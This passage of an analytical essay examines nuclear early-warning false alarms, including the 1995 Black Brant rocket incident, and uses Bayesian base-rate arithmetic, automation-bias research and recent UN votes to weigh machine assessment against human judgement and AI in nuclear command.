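Russia kept the Soviet warning system and its problems after the Cold War. On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The radar at Olenegorsk detected the rocket, and the system almost certainly raised an alarm.

The Black Brant's flight closely resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues found that its fourth stage reached about the same height and speed as a Trident's second stage. The rocket's spent third stage trailed behind it at a similar distance to a discarded Trident stage, and it dropped its nose cone at a similar point. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there, high above the atmosphere,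 could have blinded the Russian radars just before a larger attack.

Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the message most likely never reached the people operating the radar, and the rocket was much larger than anything launched from the site before. The news agency Interfax added to the confusion that afternoon by reporting that Russian defences had shot the missile down. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

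The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget, or "nuclear suitcase", to speak to his military leaders. Forden accepts this account and writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full-scale attack. In 2000 Podvig also endorsed the claim that Yeltsin had been directly involved, but he has since changed his mind. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the following day.

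Podvig's later view is more convincing, mainly because the claim depends so heavily on Yeltsin. It is also hard to see why Russia would have been close to launching. In 1995 its satellites still monitored the American missile fields continuously, and they would have shown that no ICBMs were following the rocket. They could not rule out an attack by Tridents from the Atlantic or the Pacific, which may be why, by one account, the alert lasted about ten minutes. Even if Yeltsin did open the Cheget that morning, there is no account of him sending the preliminary command.

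## Could a more reliable machine have replaced human assessment?

Better engineering could have prevented many of these alarms. People also caused several of them, as when the Soviet commander ran a training program on a live computer and the operator in Australia left a switch in the wrong position. A more reliable machine with fewer people around it might have raised fewer false alarms, but nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false even with a very good machine.

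### The base-rate problem

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (*a* × *d*) / (*a* × *d* + *f*)

Here *a* is the average number of attacks a year, *d* is the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* is the number of false alarms a year. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, none of them for an attack, so *f* is about 2.7. Nobody knows *a*. If there were one attack in 1,000 years on average and the system detected every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would be 0.001 / 2.668, or about 0.04 percent.

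Now suppose that a second, independent sensor has to confirm each alarm and removes 99 percent of the false ones. The chance that an alarm is real rises to 3.6 percent. In a severe crisis, the risk of attack might be equivalent to 10 percent a year, which is also an assumption. The results are:

| Warning system | False alarms a year | Chance an alarm is real, one attack in 1,000 years | Chance an alarm is real, crisis |
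|---|---|---|---|
| No second sensor | 2.7 | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| Independent second sensor | 0.027 | 3.6% | 79% |
| Second sensor, but one false alarm in ten has a cause that misleads both | 0.29 | 0.3% | 26% |
| Independent second sensor, but both confirm real launches made for training | 0.69 | 0.15% | 13% |

The 79 percent figure therefore depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. The last row uses the actual record, in which one of the four alarms came from the Soviet training launches of March 1980. A second sensor would have detected those missiles too, because they were real.

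Four alarms are a small sample, and officers had already looked at the data before they called these conferences. If all 147 possible threats in the same period count as alarms, the chance that a given alarm was an attack falls to about 1 in 98,000 in ordinary times. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, when both sides move their forces and hold exercises. If they tripled, the 79 percent would fall to 56 percent.

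Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm, however, makes the country more likely to ignore a real attack. If that sensor failed to detect one real attack in ten, the country would ignore one attack in ten, though the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would hardly change.

For a machine that could launch missiles by itself, the number of false alarms matters more than the percentage of alarms that are real. At 0.027 false alarms a year, it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 37 years. If leaders wanted to be 99 percent sure of an attack before launching, and attacks were expected once in 1,000 years, the machine could raise a false alarm only about once in 99,000 years. Engineers would have to watch it run without a false alarm for about 300,000 years to be 95 percent confident that it met this standard.

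The standard is looser in a crisis, at about one false alarm in 990 years, but testing whether a machine meets it would take about 3,000 years of crisis.

### What engineers could and could not test

Engineers could test some of the system's functions on real events. The Soviet Union regularly launched missiles for tests and training, so American computers could compare new exhaust signatures with recorded ones. The over-the-horizon radio system detected a high proportion of those launches, which showed how well it worked on real missiles.

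There was no such record for recognising an attack. The computers could have correctly reported every missile in March 1980 without providing any evidence of why the Soviet Union had launched them. An attack might also look different from a collection of test launches, because the attacker could jam radars, destroy satellites or choose an unusual route to confuse the defence.

None of the 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980 was an attack, so engineers training a program on examples would have had to add simulated attacks. The program would then have learned to recognise what planners imagined an attack would look like. The data behind the false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulation, so such a program might have given that alarm the highest possible rating unless it also checked whether the satellites and radars had detected anything.

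Military planners face the same difficulty with AI today. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that nuclear command offers little training data and few benchmarks, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. It adds that an enemy could tamper with the training data, for example to make the system ignore a particular threat, and the damage might stay hidden until a crisis.

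Programmers wrote the rules that the older computers followed. Those rules could be wrong, as they were when the warning system at Thule mistook the Moon for a missile attack, but an engineer could read and change them. A program that has learned from millions of examples may contain no single rule that anyone can correct.

The people assessing alarms had never seen a nuclear attack either, so the lack of real cases is a reason to distrust certainty from people as well as machines. It counts against automation in particular because people could use information from outside the warning system and could wait.

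### What people could add

The formula needs a value for *a*, which no radar measures, so somebody has to judge whether the other country has a reason to attack. Petrov did this when he reasoned that a surprise American attack was unlikely. In the table, the same confirmed alarm is 3.6 percent likely to be real in ordinary times and 79 percent likely in a crisis, so this judgement can matter as much as the second sensor.

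People can badly misjudge the context of an alarm, so their assessment is useful only when they are reasonably well informed. A Soviet leader who believed that Washington was preparing a first strike would have found the same alarm far more convincing than Petrov did. RYAN was partly an attempt to estimate the risk of a first strike from data, but its numbers and reports mostly reflected the KGB's existing fears.

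Officers also noticed details of the alarm. On 3 June 1980 the reported number of missiles kept changing, and different command posts received different numbers. If such a pattern is 100 times as common in false alarms as in real attacks, seeing it divides the odds that an alarm is real by 100. An alarm that was 79 percent likely to be real, with odds of 3.75 to 1, would then be 3.6 percent likely to be real, which cancels the increase due to the crisis.

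A computer could make this comparison, and most of the reasons officers gave for doubting an alarm could become rules in a program once somebody had thought of them. Unlike a program, officers could doubt an alarm for a reason nobody had thought of before. They could also telephone a radar site to ask what its crew was doing, or consider whether the equipment was too new to trust.

The Chatham House paper *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study by the institute, which found that human judgement had frequently averted nuclear incidents, many of them caused by "sloppy practices". But because no incident has led to nuclear war, that record could contain only successes. Unal and her colleagues also warn that people in a crisis rely on mental shortcuts and often decide by gut feeling. Petrov's "funny feeling" turned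 out to be right, but another officer might have felt that the attack was real.

### Automation bias and tired watchers

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine when better evidence is available. It can lead people to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine has not reported it.

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested how a computer aid affected 80 students who watched gauges in a simulated flight task. Some of the students had the aid, which was usually right. The gauges were always correct, and the students had been told so. Students with the aid caught only 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it caught 97 percent of the same events. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

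Students in a laboratory had much less at stake than an officer at NORAD, less training, and no colleagues at three other command posts to question what they saw. The experiment is still worrying because American officers relied on an independent source of correct information, and many of the students had such a source but did not use it.

Long periods of waiting also make people more likely to miss signals. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about a sixth of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

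With automation, officers no longer had to stare at a screen for the first sign of a missile, because a siren or a changed display alerted them. But a siren cannot help people notice a sensor that has failed silently, and people may need time after an alarm to understand what is happening.

RSIS expects automation bias to affect the use of AI in nuclear command too. It argues that operators under pressure may rely too much on a model's recommendations because these can look more objective than a person's. It offers no experiment on military officers to support this. The Cold War evidence is mixed. Nearly all the Soviet command posts that received the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s ignored it, while SAC's instructions required a response to false data whatever the officers believed.

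The clearest Cold War example of too much trust comes from the designers of the Soviet satellite system. If Ryabikhin is right, they stopped operators from looking at the satellite's picture, so later crews could not make one of the checks that had helped Petrov's crew doubt the computer.

### Would fewer false alarms have made people less willing to doubt?

Petrov and many other Soviet operators doubted their system partly because they knew it made mistakes, and NORAD's staff were used to odd data. An officer whose system had worked perfectly for twenty years would have had no experience of mistakes or odd data.

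That officer would also have more reason to believe an alarm. If a system raises one false alarm in 100 years, an alarm in the crisis described above is 91 percent likely to be real, so doubting it would usually be a mistake. The rare false alarm would be the hardest to recognise, because it would have passed every check that made the system reliable.

Whether the better machine is safer depends on how much more readily people believe it. These figures are invented, apart from the present number of false alarms and the 65 percent from Skitka's experiment:

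| | Present system | More reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2.7 a year | 1 in 100 years |
| Share that officers wrongly accept | 1 in 1,000 | 65 percent |
| How often officers accept a false alarm | Once in 375 years | Once in about 154 years |

In this example, the second system produces 267 times fewer false alarms but is still more dangerous. The two systems would be equally safe if officers accepted 27 percent of the second system's false alarms, and the second would be safer if they accepted fewer. Nobody can say whether real officers would accept more or less than 27 percent, since neither superpower ever had such a reliable system.

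Frequent false alarms are a poor way to keep operators alert, because operators can stop trusting the equipment, as they did on the DEW Line. Officers needed practice in doubting the machine, but they also needed a quick way to check whether a particular doubt was justified. SAC's officers could do this using direct lines from the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars.

### AI for sensing and AI for decisions

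The case for AI is strongest in detection. A program can learn to tell missile exhaust from sunlit clouds by using real examples of both, and operators can check its answer against radar. But there are no real cases from which it could learn to judge whether the launches are an attack. If it then recommends a response, leaders also have to trust its judgement of what the enemy wants and how the enemy will react.

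The American military already uses AI to analyse data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". Those could include anything from maintenance records to satellite warnings, so the quotation does not show that AI assesses attacks.

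Faster assessment by computer could give a president more time to think. An ICBM still takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so if a computer assessed the data two minutes sooner, the president could have nine minutes instead of seven. But commanders might use the extra minutes to plan for a faster launch, as American planners did when better satellites made launch on warning more attractive. Kimball fears that AI will make nuclear operations so fast that people cannot properly oversee the decisions or the plans behind them. RSIS likewise argues that AI could shorten the time for deliberation and diplomacy.

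Sensing and deciding are also hard to keep separate. An officer who receives one merged picture of an attack, with a confidence score, may have little left to assess. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports experts' concern that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch. A person might then give the order based on a mistake they had no way to see.

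### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed state has publicly said that it wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, but these states have been reluctant to accept international rules on the subject. The UN General Assembly's legally non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

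The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the countries against included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS adds that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. The four states below had already made promises of their own, whereas the resolution mentions none from Russia:

| Country | Vote | Promise about human control |
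|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions |
| Britain and France | Against | Human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Against | None mentioned in the resolution |

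China and the United States made their shared promise on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Trump administration has since joined Britain and France in repeating the broader promise. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three countries, says they opposed the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI.

The United States gave a different reason for voting against a wider resolution on military AI, saying it might lead to global governance with centralised control over the technology. Klare presents the two votes as part of the same outlook. That may be right, but the joint statement shows that the United States accepted the nuclear resolution's main principle and objected to its wording.

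Russia's reason, according to RSIS, was that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems.

Some countries without nuclear weapons had doubts too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said it had voted in favour but thought the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. It also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained that the sponsors had weakened the text to win over nuclear-armed states that then refused to support it.

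The newest appeal is more explicit about warning. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of weapons, and warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

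The wording of these promises matters in practice. The American and Soviet systems of the early 1980s would probably have kept the promise that China and the United States made in 2024, since people still had to decide whether to launch. The broader promise, which also covers "informing" the decision, might have been harder for the Soviet Union to keep because, if Podvig is right, its computers could send an alarm to the General Staff before any officer had judged whether it was real.
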